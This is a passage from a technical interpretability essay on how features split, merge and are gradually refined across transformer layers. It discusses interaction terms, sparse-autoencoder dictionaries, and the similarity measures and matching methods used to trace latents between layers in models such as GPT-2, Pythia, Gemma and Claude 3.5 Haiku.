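where e·x measures how much of e the vector x contains. If both properties are present, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the neuron fires. If only one is present, the sum is 0, and if neither is, the sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron can then write a new direction n into the residual stream, and n will appear only when both properties do.

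The table shows four kinds of token passing through a layer that both splits and merges features. It omits everything in the residual stream except the two properties, so 0 means that neither is present.

| | Before attention | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "evidence" in court | e | e + c | e + c + n |
| "evidence" elsewhere | e | e | e |
| Another word in court | 0 | c | c |
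| Another word elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference that court makes to "evidence" | 0 | c | c + n |
| Interaction term | 0 | 0 | n |

The interaction term is the part of the representation that appears only when the two properties occur together. It equals the vector for the joint case, minus the vectors for the two single cases, plus the vector for neither. After attention, it is (e + c) − e − c + 0 = 0, and after the MLP, it is (e + c + n) − e − c + 0 = n. The two steps may also happen in different layers, in which case the later layer starts from the middle column.

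Attention added new information to the position but left the interaction term at zero. The MLP gave the combination its own direction, which added no information because e + c already distinguished court evidence from everything else. "Refining a concept" could mean either change, so it helps to specify which one a layer made.

A separate direction matters because much of what later layers do with the stream begins with a linear readout, a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. Hänni and colleagues call a property strictly linearly represented if some readout is always within a small error ε of 1 when the property is present and of 0 when it is absent. No readout can meet this standard for court evidence after attention alone. The vector in each of the four cases is a plain sum of its parts, so the readouts for the joint case and for neither must add up to the same total as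 the readouts for the two single cases. The correct values would total 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so at least one of the four readouts is off by 0.25 or more. Once the MLP has written n, a readout along n is exact.

Attention can also produce an interaction term, because a head's attention weights depend on the position that receives information as well as the positions that supply it. If a head attends to legal context only when the current word is "evidence", it adds c only in the joint case. The four vectors are then e + c, e, 0 and 0, and the interaction term is c. At these positions, c now marks a combination, although it is not a new direction.

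### Narrow latents without a conjunction

A wide dictionary can have a latent for court evidence after attention or after the MLP, with or without n. An SAE's encoder has the same form as the neuron above. A composite latent whose encoder computes √2(e·x + c·x − 1) has activation √2 when the input is e + c and does not fire when the input is e, c or 0. Its own threshold makes it selective, and the language model may have no corresponding neuron.

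*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post about linear probes, makes the same observation about AND and OR. If a model represents two properties linearly, a probe can pick out "both" by setting a high threshold on their sum and "at least one" by setting a low threshold. Neither requires any further computation by the model. A single threshold can't isolate "exactly one", or XOR, because its cases lie between "neither" and "both".

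An accurate linear probe for XOR therefore means that an interaction term is present. Without one, the four vectors form a plain sum, and the readouts for "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as the readouts for the two single cases, so the first two readouts can't both be below a threshold while the other two are above it.

The post's author expected such probes to fail for pairs of properties whose combination is not useful to the model. The main experiment used statements about where cities are, half with "Alice:" in front and half with "Bob:", each in a plain and a negated form. At layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes could tell which statements had exactly one of the two properties "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation". Probes for this and other XORs were perfect or nearly perfect in every case the author tried. A reader who tried a similar test on another model reached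 only 75% accuracy, which a probe can also achieve by computing OR.

An interaction term can thus exist even when no concept requires it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its inputs linearly readable, as long as few inputs are present at once. The post describes repeating the LLaMA experiments on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and concludes that randomness probably doesn't explain the original results. Its preferred explanation, offered with little confidence, is that the model computes many other features that happen to correlate with the combination.

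Attention and rescaling, two more common parts of a transformer, can also leave small interaction terms. In the comments on the post, one reader suggests that an attention head that helps write two features will contribute less to each when both are present, because its weights have to add up to 1. Rescaling has a similar effect. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 5 and is perpendicular to e and c. The vector then has length √26 with e alone and √27 with both, so rescaling to a standard length makes the e component about 2% smaller when c is also present. This difference carries over to anything a layer copies from the rescaled vector.

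A test for refinement should therefore consider the size of the interaction term and whether later layers use it. In the LLaMA experiments, "Alice" and negation appeared in the third and first principal components respectively, which are among the directions in which the vectors vary most. Their XOR became visible only from the sixth component on. The interaction term is more likely to be large when a combination has consequences of its own. The post gives the example of the first name Michael and the last name Jordan, which together identify a person. The model has to know things about him that hold for neither name alone. Court evidence could be such a case, since different words are likely to follow it, but a model might also predict those words fairly well from e and c separately.

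Looking for a single neuron doesn't settle whether a layer computes the AND of two properties, because the layer may spread that computation over many neurons. Giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons for a thousand properties. Hänni and colleagues show that a layer can use far fewer by connecting each neuron to a random selection of properties and having it fire when at least two of them are present. The average over all neurons connected to both "evidence" and "court" then approximates the AND of the two, because the accidental contributions from other properties are small. Their proofs assume that each property is either present or absent and that the network is large enough, so they show what a layer could do more than what trained models do.

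### Rescaling and rotation

A layer can also change how strongly the stream represents a distinction without adding information. Suppose that layer t already contains legal context, but weakly, so that "evidence" in court is e + 0.2c. If half of all uses are in court, a dictionary that covers both uses with one latent has an average squared error of 0.01 from ignoring the context. If the next layer strengthens the context to e + c, that error rises 25-fold to 0.25. A dictionary that previously reduced total error more by using a second latent elsewhere may now use it to separate the two contexts. The interaction term is zero both before and after the change.

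This is a borderline case of refinement. The model only amplified a distinction that an earlier layer had made, although later layers can detect the stronger signal more reliably.

A rotation instead replaces the directions e and c with new directions e′ and c′. Every distinction survives, and e′ + c′ is still a plain sum. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) reports what looks like such a change in a study of Greek sentences with usual and unusual word orders. Between about layer 5 and layer 19, linear classifiers that recognized the sentence type at one layer also worked at many others. A classifier trained on layers 20 to 31 did worse than chance on earlier layers and labeled nearly every sentence as having the usual order. The model represented the sentence type at both depths, but in different linear formats. Someone comparing decoder directions across such a change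 could miss that latents before and after it represent the same thing.

A change of format can resemble a split even without an SAE. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found one that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equivalent neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This resembles a split because several neurons replace one, but the car feature has not been divided into more specific features.

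Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, used an affine map to estimate how much of a layer's content comes from earlier layers. Such a map multiplies the earlier vector by a matrix and adds a constant, so it can rescale and rotate the vector but can't compute a conjunction or look at other positions. In the language models Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, the map predicted a large share of the variation several layers later. They then trained SAEs only on what the map didn't predict.

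The resulting dictionaries reconstructed the original vectors less accurately than ordinary SAEs did, but their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less. In Gemma-2-9B, replacing the vectors at several layers at once with ordinary SAE reconstructions raised prediction loss by 1.59 to 2.37, depending on the spacing of the layers, compared with 0.74 to 1.09 for the new dictionaries. The directions in the new dictionaries also overlapped less with one another. This fits the idea that separate dictionaries use many latents to describe the same inherited content, though ordinary SAEs did better in a test of removing unwanted information from Pythia.

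The map doesn't cleanly separate old content from new. If the four cases in the table are equally common, the best linear prediction of the strength of n is half the sum of the two properties' strengths, minus 0.25. This prediction accounts for two thirds of the variance of n, even though n is computed nonlinearly, and leaves a third for the new dictionary. Poduval and colleagues also point out the opposite limit, that predictable structure that isn't linear stays in the part they treat as new.

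### When the layer and the dictionary both contribute

The routes above can combine with the biases of SAE training. Suppose that attention adds c to "evidence" in a trial report and the MLP does nothing further. At the earlier layer, one latent along e covers every use of the word. At the later layer, the vectors are e + c in court and e elsewhere, and two dictionaries can represent them equally well:

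| | Latents that fire on "evidence" in court | Latents that fire on "evidence" elsewhere | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | "evidence"; legal writing | "evidence" | The parent stays and a context latent joins it |
| Dictionary B | court evidence | other evidence | The parent splits in two |

Dictionary B has the lower L1 penalty, for the same reasons that composite latents are favored at a single layer. Both dictionaries describe the output of the same layer, and the interaction term is zero in both. The layer added the information needed to distinguish the two uses of "evidence" in either dictionary, but the split into two kinds comes from dictionary B.

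If researchers switch off the attention head that supplies c, the court evidence latent in dictionary B stops firing. This result supports the claim that the layer supplied the legal context, but not that it formed a concept of court evidence. If the model treats court evidence as a concept in its own right, there should also be an n, and removing n while leaving e and c in place should change the output.

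The "evidence" latents of GPT-2 small may well be an example of this, because a latent for court evidence at layer 4 would look much the same whether or not an MLP had turned the combination of "court" and "evidence" into a separate feature.

The opposite error is also possible, where the model forms a conjunction but no split is visible in the dictionaries. An MLP may write an n that is small, or that matters on few tokens, while the next dictionary keeps "evidence" and "legal writing" as separate latents and leaves n in its reconstruction error.

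### How MLP outputs create later latents

Droste and colleagues tried to find places where existing content and an MLP's output jointly produce a latent in the next layer. Their main experiment covers the step from layer 7 to layer 8 in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained three TopK dictionaries of 33,024 latents each: one on the residual stream after layer 7, one on the MLP output of layer 8, and one on the residual stream after layer 8. From these they formed triples

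s + u → t

where s is a state latent in the earlier stream, u an update latent in the MLP output and t a target latent in the later stream. In the central example, s might be legal writing, u whatever the MLP writes about the word, and t court evidence.

To measure the MLP's effect on a target latent t, they used the layer 8 dictionary to encode the residual stream after layer 8, both with the MLP output included and with it subtracted. The difference between the two activations of t is the change due to the MLP. Because both activations come from one dictionary, the result can't simply reflect a difference in how the layer 7 and layer 8 dictionaries divide up meaning. However, the dictionary was not trained on vectors without the MLP output and may encode them poorly.

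Droste and colleagues then ranked the triples by an interaction score. If z is the activation of t, and E stands for an average over tokens, the score is

(E[z | s, u] − E[z | s] − E[z | u] + E[z]) / std(z)

The first average covers tokens where both s and u fire, the second covers tokens where s fires, the third covers tokens where u fires, and the last covers all tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation of z makes latents with large and small activations comparable. Suppose s and u are independent and each fires at strength 1 on half of all tokens. If t fires at strength 1 only when both do, the score is (1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25)/0.43, or about 0.58. If t adds the two activations, the score is (2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1)/0.71 = 0.

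The score resembles the interaction term but uses a latent's activations instead of the vectors themselves. This matters because a latent's threshold can create an interaction. For example, if the state supplies e, the MLP writes c, and the target is a composite latent that fires only on e + c, the score is 0.58 even though the vectors simply add.

In the final step, Droste and colleagues tested causation by ablating, or removing, u. On tokens where s and u were both active, they subtracted u's contribution from the MLP output, rebuilt the residual stream and encoded it again. They counted an effect as strong if the average activation of t changed by at least two of its standard deviations. They also compared decoder directions to see whether looking for a state or update latent similar to the target would have found the strong triples. A second experiment used published dictionaries for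 Gemma-3-4B.

| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate triples | 199,004,232 | 146,283,098 |
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.7 | 33,550 (88.0%) | 6,506 (53.6%) |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.4 | 23,677 (62.1%) | 2,291 (18.9%) |

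In Pythia, most of the strong effects involved a target that closely resembled neither the state latent nor the update latent. However, of the 3,211 triples in which the update and the target had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, 70.2% showed a strong effect. Droste and colleagues suggest that the MLP simply writes the new feature in these cases. Such direct writing explains a much larger share of the strong effects in Gemma, where the 30,000 triples with the most similar update and target latents include 68.2% of them. The corresponding list for state and target latents includes only 13.8%.

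A smaller test on Pythia removed state latents and measured the resulting change in update latents. Of 4,096 highly ranked pairs, 3,765 showed a strong effect, and the median change was about 41 standard deviations. The MLP's output therefore depends heavily on what the residual stream already contains. This dependence is necessary for a conjunction but doesn't prove one, because a purely linear layer's output would also depend on its input.

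The low cosines are similarly ambiguous. A target that points along e + c + n has a cosine of only 0.58 with each part, so a real conjunction can fall below the 0.7 threshold, but so can a composite of three perpendicular features that don't interact. Droste and colleagues explain that two latents unlike the target can still activate it when their combined contributions move the stream into the region where it fires, but this is true of plain sums as well as conjunctions. The study gives good evidence that MLP outputs help activate later latents in ways that depend on the existing state, but it is unknown how many of those latents correspond to new directions in the model. The triples also aren't splits as such, because each has only one state latent and one target, and the study doesn't check whether several targets divide up a parent.

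Droste and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. Their full test covers one pair of layers in one small model, with dictionaries they trained themselves. The Gemma test covers only the highest-ranked triples, so it doesn't measure what share of all strong transitions a comparison of directions would find. To keep the search manageable, they considered only the most active latents on each token, so the list of triples is incomplete. A strong effect could be positive or negative, so some updates may suppress their targets. The study didn't cover attention, which has to supply the context in the "evidence" example.

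Other work suggests that conjunctions may be a fairly small part of what MLPs do. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of SAEs on the input and output of an MLP, with an added penalty that favors output latents that depend on only a few input latents. In Pythia models, the resulting map from input latents to output latents was mostly linear. An exactly linear map can't create an interaction term. However, a ReLU neuron is linear as long as it stays above its threshold, so a map can look linear around a given token and still contain conjunctions. The result also doesn't contradict that of Droste and colleagues, because they searched nearly 200 million candidates for the strongest interactions.

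### Merging as the addition of a shared direction

A layer merges two features when it adds a shared direction to both. Suppose the spellings "colour" and "color" start as perpendicular vectors r and s, each of length 1. An MLP that recognizes both spellings can add 2m to each vector, where m is a unit vector for their shared meaning, perpendicular to r and s. The vectors become r + 2m and s + 2m, and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8.

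The difference between them is r − s both before and after, so the spelling information is still present. A complete merge, in which later layers can no longer distinguish the two, requires deletion as well as addition.

Interaction terms don't help with this kind of merge, because a word can't have both spellings at once. The layer doesn't need a nonlinear computation either, since a linear map can send both r and s to m. The relevant quantities are the part the two vectors share and the part in which they differ.

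These two parts affect the dictionary differently. If the spellings are equally common and we ignore the sparsity penalty and the decoder's offset, a single latent for both lowers the average squared error by 0.5 before the merge and by 4.5 after it. Adding a second latent to distinguish the spellings lowers it by another 0.5 in both cases. Adding m therefore makes a broad latent much more useful but doesn't change the benefit of separating the spellings. If the two narrow latents disappear at the next layer, either the layer also weakened the spellings or the dictionary could lower its loss more by using those latents for other features. Only a weakening of the spellings would mean that the model has begun to discard the distinction.

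Olah and colleagues found a merge in InceptionV1 without using a learned dictionary. Over three layers, the network has separate groups of neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Each group inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Neurons in the next step take input from both groups and respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

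The circuit was read from the neurons and the weights that connect them, without a separately trained SAE that could have merged left-facing and right-facing heads. The weights also reflect the geometry of the image. A left-facing head excites the final neuron over a region that extends to one side, and a right-facing head does so over a region that extends to the other, so the snout can end up in the same place. The example shows that networks can handle cases separately and then unite them, even when a simpler design that ignored orientation from the start was available.

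InceptionV1 is less informative about how often features merge in language models. It computes each layer's neurons from those of the previous layer, whereas a transformer layer adds to a running sum, so InceptionV1 more easily loses a distinction that later neurons ignore. Single neurons are also an imperfect substitute for features. Olah and colleagues found one neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, but this is not a merge of three cases into one concept.

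### Merging and re-splitting languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a merge and a later split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In early layers, many of the active features were specific to one language. In the middle layers, the three prompts activated largely the same features for smallness, for opposites and for the answer "large". In late layers, features for particular words in particular languages became prominent, such as one for "big" in Chinese.

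Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features across all layers. A cross-layer transcoder is a learned dictionary that, unlike an SAE, replaces the model's MLPs and approximates their outputs. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped into the shared parts of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts.

To see whether the pattern was general, the researchers collected paragraphs on many topics along with their translations. For each layer, they measured overlap as the number of features active on both versions of a paragraph divided by the number active on at least one. Compared with pairs of unrelated paragraphs, the overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

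The overlap alone can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the dictionary's granularity. If the dictionary divided early layers more finely than middle ones, translations would share fewer features in early layers even if the model represented them equally similarly throughout. The interventions are stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, and the model then gave a synonym in the right language for all three prompts. Replacing "small" with "hot", again using features from English, also worked. If the three circuits had looked alike only because the dictionary was coarse, they should not have responded correctly to features taken from one of them.

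The evidence has limits. The synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the prompt they came from, although the answer changed at about four times. One important step, from "opposite" and "small" to "large", seems to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the method doesn't capture. The merge is also only partial, because the shared features have stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages.

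The model also keeps track of the language while it uses the shared features, just as it keeps the spellings of "colour" distinct after adding their shared meaning. Features for opening quotation marks in a given language indicate which language is in use. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the early features that detect the language, the model gave an answer with the same meaning in the new language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) likewise finds that a small set of features in the last layers encodes the language linearly, using information from early layers. Changing these features replaces one language with another.

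The later split may then come from combining two things that were already separate. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* describes multilingual generation as the interaction of two processes, one that maintains the target language and one that represents the meaning. A feature for "big" in Chinese could arise from a conjunction of the two, but a plain sum might be enough. If the meaning "large" adds 1 to the score of every word for large, and Chinese adds 1 to the score of every Chinese word, then the Chinese word for large scores 2 and all other words score 1 or 0, so the right word gets the highest score without an interaction term. A dictionary could still have a separate latent for each word in each language, which would look like one concept splitting into several.

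### Gradual refinement

All the examples so far assume that a change happens at a particular layer. Some interpretability researchers suspect that models often build features gradually over many layers, and that the intermediate stages don't correspond to anything a person would name. A layer has limited capacity and runs many computations at once, so it may be more efficient to spread each computation across several layers than to finish them one by one.

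Gradual change makes the position of a split hard to interpret. Suppose that attention adds legal context to "evidence" in four equal steps of 0.25c, one at each layer. If half of the uses are in court, a single latent that ignores the context has an average squared error of about 0.02 after the first step, then 0.06, 0.14 and 0.25. If a dictionary adds a second latent only when that reduces the error by at least 0.1, the split appears at the third layer, even though all four layers added the same amount of context. A wider dictionary, which would add a latent for a smaller reduction in error, would show the split earlier.

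Conjunctions can have a different kind of unfinished stage. An early MLP might write n for most evidence in court but also for evidence at a parliamentary inquiry, and later layers might subtract n where it doesn't belong. Between those layers, n represents a mixed group of cases that is not yet a finished concept. A dictionary for one of the layers in between still has to describe the vectors, perhaps with several narrow latents that disappear a layer or two later. Such latents would reflect the model's computation, but not a concept that it refines and keeps.

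Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for gradual formation in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, which examines how models choose between facts learned in training and contradictory facts in the prompt. They added each relevant latent's decoder direction to the residual stream and recorded which latents rose most in that layer and later ones. The same latents rose whether they used 10 examples or 200. In Gemma-2-9B, steering eight selected latents across several layers made the model follow the prompt more often than steering any one of them, and they conclude that the choice takes place over a range of layers. However, some later latents probably rose without further computation, because a direction added at one layer remains in the stream and can activate similar latents in later layers.

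Other intermediate stages do have natural descriptions. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. But Dallas, Texas and Austin are distinct concepts, so a chain of them could have clear stages even if each concept took several layers to form. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so examples with clear stages may be overrepresented.

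## What splits and merges look like in measurements between layers

To survey a whole model, researchers compare every latent at one layer with every latent at the next. In GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents per layer, this gives about 600 million pairs between each layer and the next. That is too many to inspect by hand, so researchers choose a similarity measure and a rule for deciding which pairs match. A split produces a recognizable pattern in most common measures, but some matching rules can't record it.

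### Measures of similarity

Balcells and colleagues use four measures of how two latents fire on the same text. Let U be the set of tokens on which a latent at the earlier layer (the upstream latent) is active, and D the set on which a latent at the next layer (the downstream latent) is active. Three of the measures count tokens:

sufficiency = |U ∩ D| / |U|

necessity = |U ∩ D| / |D|

Jaccard similarity = |U ∩ D| / |U ∪ D|

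Here |U ∩ D| is the number of tokens on which both latents are active, and |U ∪ D| is the number on which at least one is. Sufficiency is how often the downstream latent fires when the upstream one does, and necessity is how often the upstream latent fires when the downstream one does. The fourth measure, Pearson correlation, uses activation strengths and measures how close their relationship is to a straight line.

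Suvorikova and colleagues use a close relative of Pearson correlation, the activation cosine. If h and k are the activations of two latents and E is an average over tokens, it equals

E[hk] / √(E[h²] E[k²])

Pearson correlation differs from the cosine similarity of activations only in subtracting each latent's average activation first. Most latents fire rarely, so their averages are close to zero and the two measures give nearly the same value. Decoder cosine compares the directions two latents write and does not depend on when they fire.

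### The trace of a split

Suvorikova and colleagues derive the activation cosine for the idealized split described earlier, in which each child fires at the parent's strength z on its own share of the parent's tokens and nowhere else. Here, a latent's energy means its average squared activation. The parent's energy is m = E[z²], and child i's energy mᵢ is the part of m that comes from that child's tokens.

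The product of the two activations is z² on the child's tokens and zero everywhere else, so its average is also mᵢ. The activation cosine between parent and child is then

mᵢ / √(m × mᵢ) = √(mᵢ/m)

Each child's cosine with the parent is the square root of its share of the parent's energy, so four equal children each have a cosine of 0.5. The squared cosines add up to 1 if the children cover all of the parent's firing, and to less than 1 if they miss some of it.

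The table gives the other measures for a parent that splits into four equal children, each covering a quarter of its tokens, and for the reverse case, in which four equal latents merge into one.

| | Activation cosine | Jaccard | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A latent and its unchanged counterpart | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A parent and one of its four children | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
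| One of four latents and the latent they merge into | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

If the parent fires on 1% of tokens at a constant strength, its Pearson correlation with each child is 0.498, almost the same as the cosine. Pearson correlation, Jaccard similarity and the cosines are symmetric, so they can't distinguish a split from a merge when measured on a single pair of features. Necessity and sufficiency swap values between a split and a merge, so comparing them shows which one occurred.

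Sufficiency depends only on token counts, while the cosine also depends on how strongly the feature fires. If one of the four children covers uses of "evidence" on which the parent fires twice as strongly as on the rest, that child has 4/7 of the parent's energy. Its cosine is then 0.76 and that of each of the other three is 0.38, but all four still have a sufficiency of 0.25.

The same arithmetic applies to absorption, but the shares are uneven. If narrower latents take over a fraction φ of a broad latent's energy, the broad latent's cosine with its reduced counterpart is √(1 − φ). At φ = 0.1, the cosine is about 0.95, so the two look almost identical even though the later one has lost a tenth of the original energy.

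Real measurements are less tidy, partly because researchers have to choose a cutoff above which a latent counts as active. Balcells and colleagues set it at 20% of each latent's own maximum. Suppose an "evidence" latent peaks at 10 in legal text, while its child for scientific text peaks at 4. The parent's cutoff is then 2 and the child's is 0.8. On a scientific token where both fire at strength 1, only the child counts as active. If this happens on a third of the child's active tokens, its necessity is 0.67 instead of 1.

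A high necessity can also occur by chance. A latent that fires on 60% of tokens has a necessity of about 0.6 with any unrelated latent. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, use the same ratio to link broad and narrow latents across layers. To exclude accidental links, they also require the two latents to fire together more than twice as often as they would by chance.

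A necessity near 1 can also indicate a conjunction. When a downstream latent has a necessity near 1 with each of two upstream latents, Balcells and colleagues treat it as an approximate AND of the two. They use sufficiency in the same way to find approximate ORs. For example, a court evidence latent could have a necessity near 1 with both "evidence" and "legal writing". It would look like the child of a split when compared with "evidence" alone, and like a conjunction when compared with both. As with other composite latents, neither pattern requires an interaction term.

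### When firing and direction disagree

Two latents can write the same direction without ever firing together, or always fire together while writing perpendicular directions. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two examples. In the first, the vector always points along a direction g, with varying strength z. One latent fires when z is at most 2, and the other fires when z is above 2. Both write g, so their decoder cosine is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation cosine is 0. In the second, the vector is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent writes g₁ and the other writes g₂, so their decoder cosine is 0, but they always fire together at the same strength, so their activation cosine is 1.

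In the first example, two children of an ideal split have the same direction but never fire on the same token. A search for similar directions would find the parent and all its children, while a search for co-firing would link each child to the parent but not to the other children.

Between layers, decoder cosine also depends on what the layer adds. If attention adds legal context c to "evidence", a later latent for court evidence can point along e + c, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the earlier direction e. A merge can lower the cosine much further. In the earlier example, "colour" and "color" have the vectors r + 2m and s + 2m, and a latent for both spellings points roughly along the average of these vectors. Its cosine with r or s is only 0.24, although it fires whenever either spelling appears.

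However, a lower decoder cosine doesn't prove that the layer did anything, because a composite latent in a wider dictionary at the same layer can have the same cosine with e.

Causal similarity, a third option, compares how the model's output changes when researchers remove one latent's contribution with how it changes when they remove the other's. If the output depends linearly on the vector, causal similarity equals the activation cosine multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output. In that case, one of four equal children can have a causal similarity of at most 0.5 with its parent. Suvorikova and colleagues also show that two latents with nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if the component their directions share doesn't affect the output.

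### Transport fractions

A score for each pair doesn't show how the latents of one dictionary jointly divide up those of another. Suvorikova and colleagues address this with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Each latent has a mass equal to its share of its dictionary's total energy. A transport plan moves all the mass of the first dictionary to the second so that each latent in the second receives exactly its own mass. The penalty for moving mass between two latents is higher the lower their activation cosine is. The method picks the plan with the lowest total penalty, including an extra term that favors spreading the mass out.

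In an isolated split into four equal children, 25% of the parent's mass goes to each child, and 100% of each child's mass comes from the parent. A merge reverses these numbers. In absorption, the fraction of the broad latent's mass that goes to the absorbing latent approaches φ as the penalty shrinks.

These results hold when the plan includes only the latents involved. In a full dictionary, all latents compete for the same mass, and the plan must assign all of each latent's mass even if nothing in the other dictionary resembles that latent. The fractions therefore always add up to 1, so a sum of 1 doesn't show that a split is complete.

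One real example comes from two SAEs with 64 latents each, trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. One latent in each SAE responds to words like "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass goes to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass, so nearly all of one latent corresponds to about half of the other. Both SAEs used the same layer and training data and differed only in their random starting weights, so neither layer nor width can explain the asymmetry.

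Transport fractions also depend on the text. Using the same dictionaries, Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether selected fractions differed between stories about animals and stories about families. They found a statistically significant difference in 91 of 120 tests.

### From one location to two layers

Suvorikova and colleagues compare SAEs trained at the same location in a model, so both dictionaries describe the same vectors. Activation cosine can also be used to compare two layers, because each layer's latents have an activation for every token. The derivation for splits also holds between layers, provided the children fire in proportion to the parent. Doubling every activation at the later layer doesn't change the cosine.

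If the layer changes the strengths unevenly, a child's cosine with its parent is √(mᵢ/m) times the cosine between their activations on the child's tokens. Here mᵢ/m is still the fraction of the parent's energy that falls on those tokens. If that fraction is a quarter and the cosine on the child's tokens is 0.9, the child's cosine with its parent is 0.45 instead of 0.5.

Causal similarity also remains well defined between layers, because the effects of removing a latent at either layer can be measured on the same model output. Decoder cosine similarity is less reliable, because a layer can rotate or replace directions.

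Transport fractions need the most care. Growth that affects all latents equally cancels out, since each latent's mass is a share of the total. But suppose a layer amplifies legal writing, so that the latent for it rises from 1% to 2% of the dictionary's energy. At least half of that latent's mass at the later layer must then come from other latents. The transport plan appears to show a merge, even though the latent still fires on the same tokens.

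### A strict threshold in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues computed their four measures for all 11 pairs of adjacent layers in GPT-2 small, using 10 million tokens of varied text. They call a latent "passed through" if its Pearson correlation with at least one latent at the next layer is 0.95 or more. A latent disappears if no latent at the next layer meets this threshold, and appears if none at the previous layer does.

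By this rule, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops.

The threshold of 0.95 came from an informal experiment. A person judged whether random pairs of latents with automatically generated descriptions meant the same thing, and adjusted the threshold until the pairs near it seemed equivalent. This is a sensible way to find latents that stay the same, but it misses splits, because in an ideal split a child needs at least 90% of the parent's energy to reach a cosine of 0.95, and two children can never both exceed a cosine of 0.71.

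An even split of "evidence" into legal and other uses therefore counts as one disappearance and two appearances, just as if the layer had deleted one feature and computed two unrelated ones. If legal uses had 95% of the energy, the survey would instead record one latent passing through and one appearing.

The totals can't show whether splits outnumber merges either. The dictionaries all have the same width, so if four latents replace one, the next dictionary has three fewer for everything else. Unless some latents were previously unused, others must then merge or disappear, whatever the layer does.

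Balcells and colleagues also checked whether features that seemed to disappear were still in the residual stream but missing from the next dictionary. If so, the next SAE's reconstruction error should contain the old latent's direction on tokens where that latent fired. They found no sign of this and concluded that these features no longer exist at the next layer, possibly because they split or merge with others.

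The check doesn't support that much. If the next dictionary describes the same content with several narrower latents, those latents reconstruct it and leave nothing in the error, while the stream still contains all of it. The check also covered only latents with a necessity below 0.4 with every latent at the next layer. The parent in a clean split has a necessity of 1 with each child, so the check excluded it. A latent that merges with others is included if it accounts for less than 40% of the merged latent's firing. The result is therefore compatible with merging or deletion, but provides little evidence about clean splits.

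The survey's direct evidence for splitting is a set of examples. An algorithm that groups strongly linked latents found some groups in which a general latent, such as the one for "evidence", comes before latents for the same word in mutually exclusive contexts. Balcells and colleagues do not report how many such groups they found, and they say they have no theory of how this specialization occurs.

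Narrow children are also easy to miss because they fire rarely. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of all pairs fired together on ten or fewer of the 10 million tokens. Most of these pairs are presumably unrelated, but a pair whose child fires once in a million tokens would be among them. Using 100 million tokens changed the Pearson correlations by only 0.00019 on average. But most correlations are close to zero, so this average is weak evidence about the few pairs that matter for splits.

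### One-to-one matching in Gemma 2

*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced the Gemma 2 dictionaries, lists as an open problem whether persistent features can be matched across adjacent layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) proposes a method called SAE Match, which uses only the weights of the SAEs, without running any text through the model. It pairs the roughly 16,000 latents at one layer one-to-one with those at the next, choosing the pairing that minimizes the total squared difference between the partners' weights.

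The residual stream grows with depth, which would distort this comparison. SAE Match corrects for this by multiplying each latent's decoder direction by that latent's activation threshold, which rises along with the stream.

To test the pairs in Gemma 2 2B, Balagansky and colleagues had a language model rate the descriptions of paired latents as the same, possibly the same or different. They collected about 1,600 ratings along 100 paths through 16 layers. Almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, possibly partly because of problems with the dictionaries themselves, but the share rose after layer 10. For latents starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually and remained significant for about five layers.

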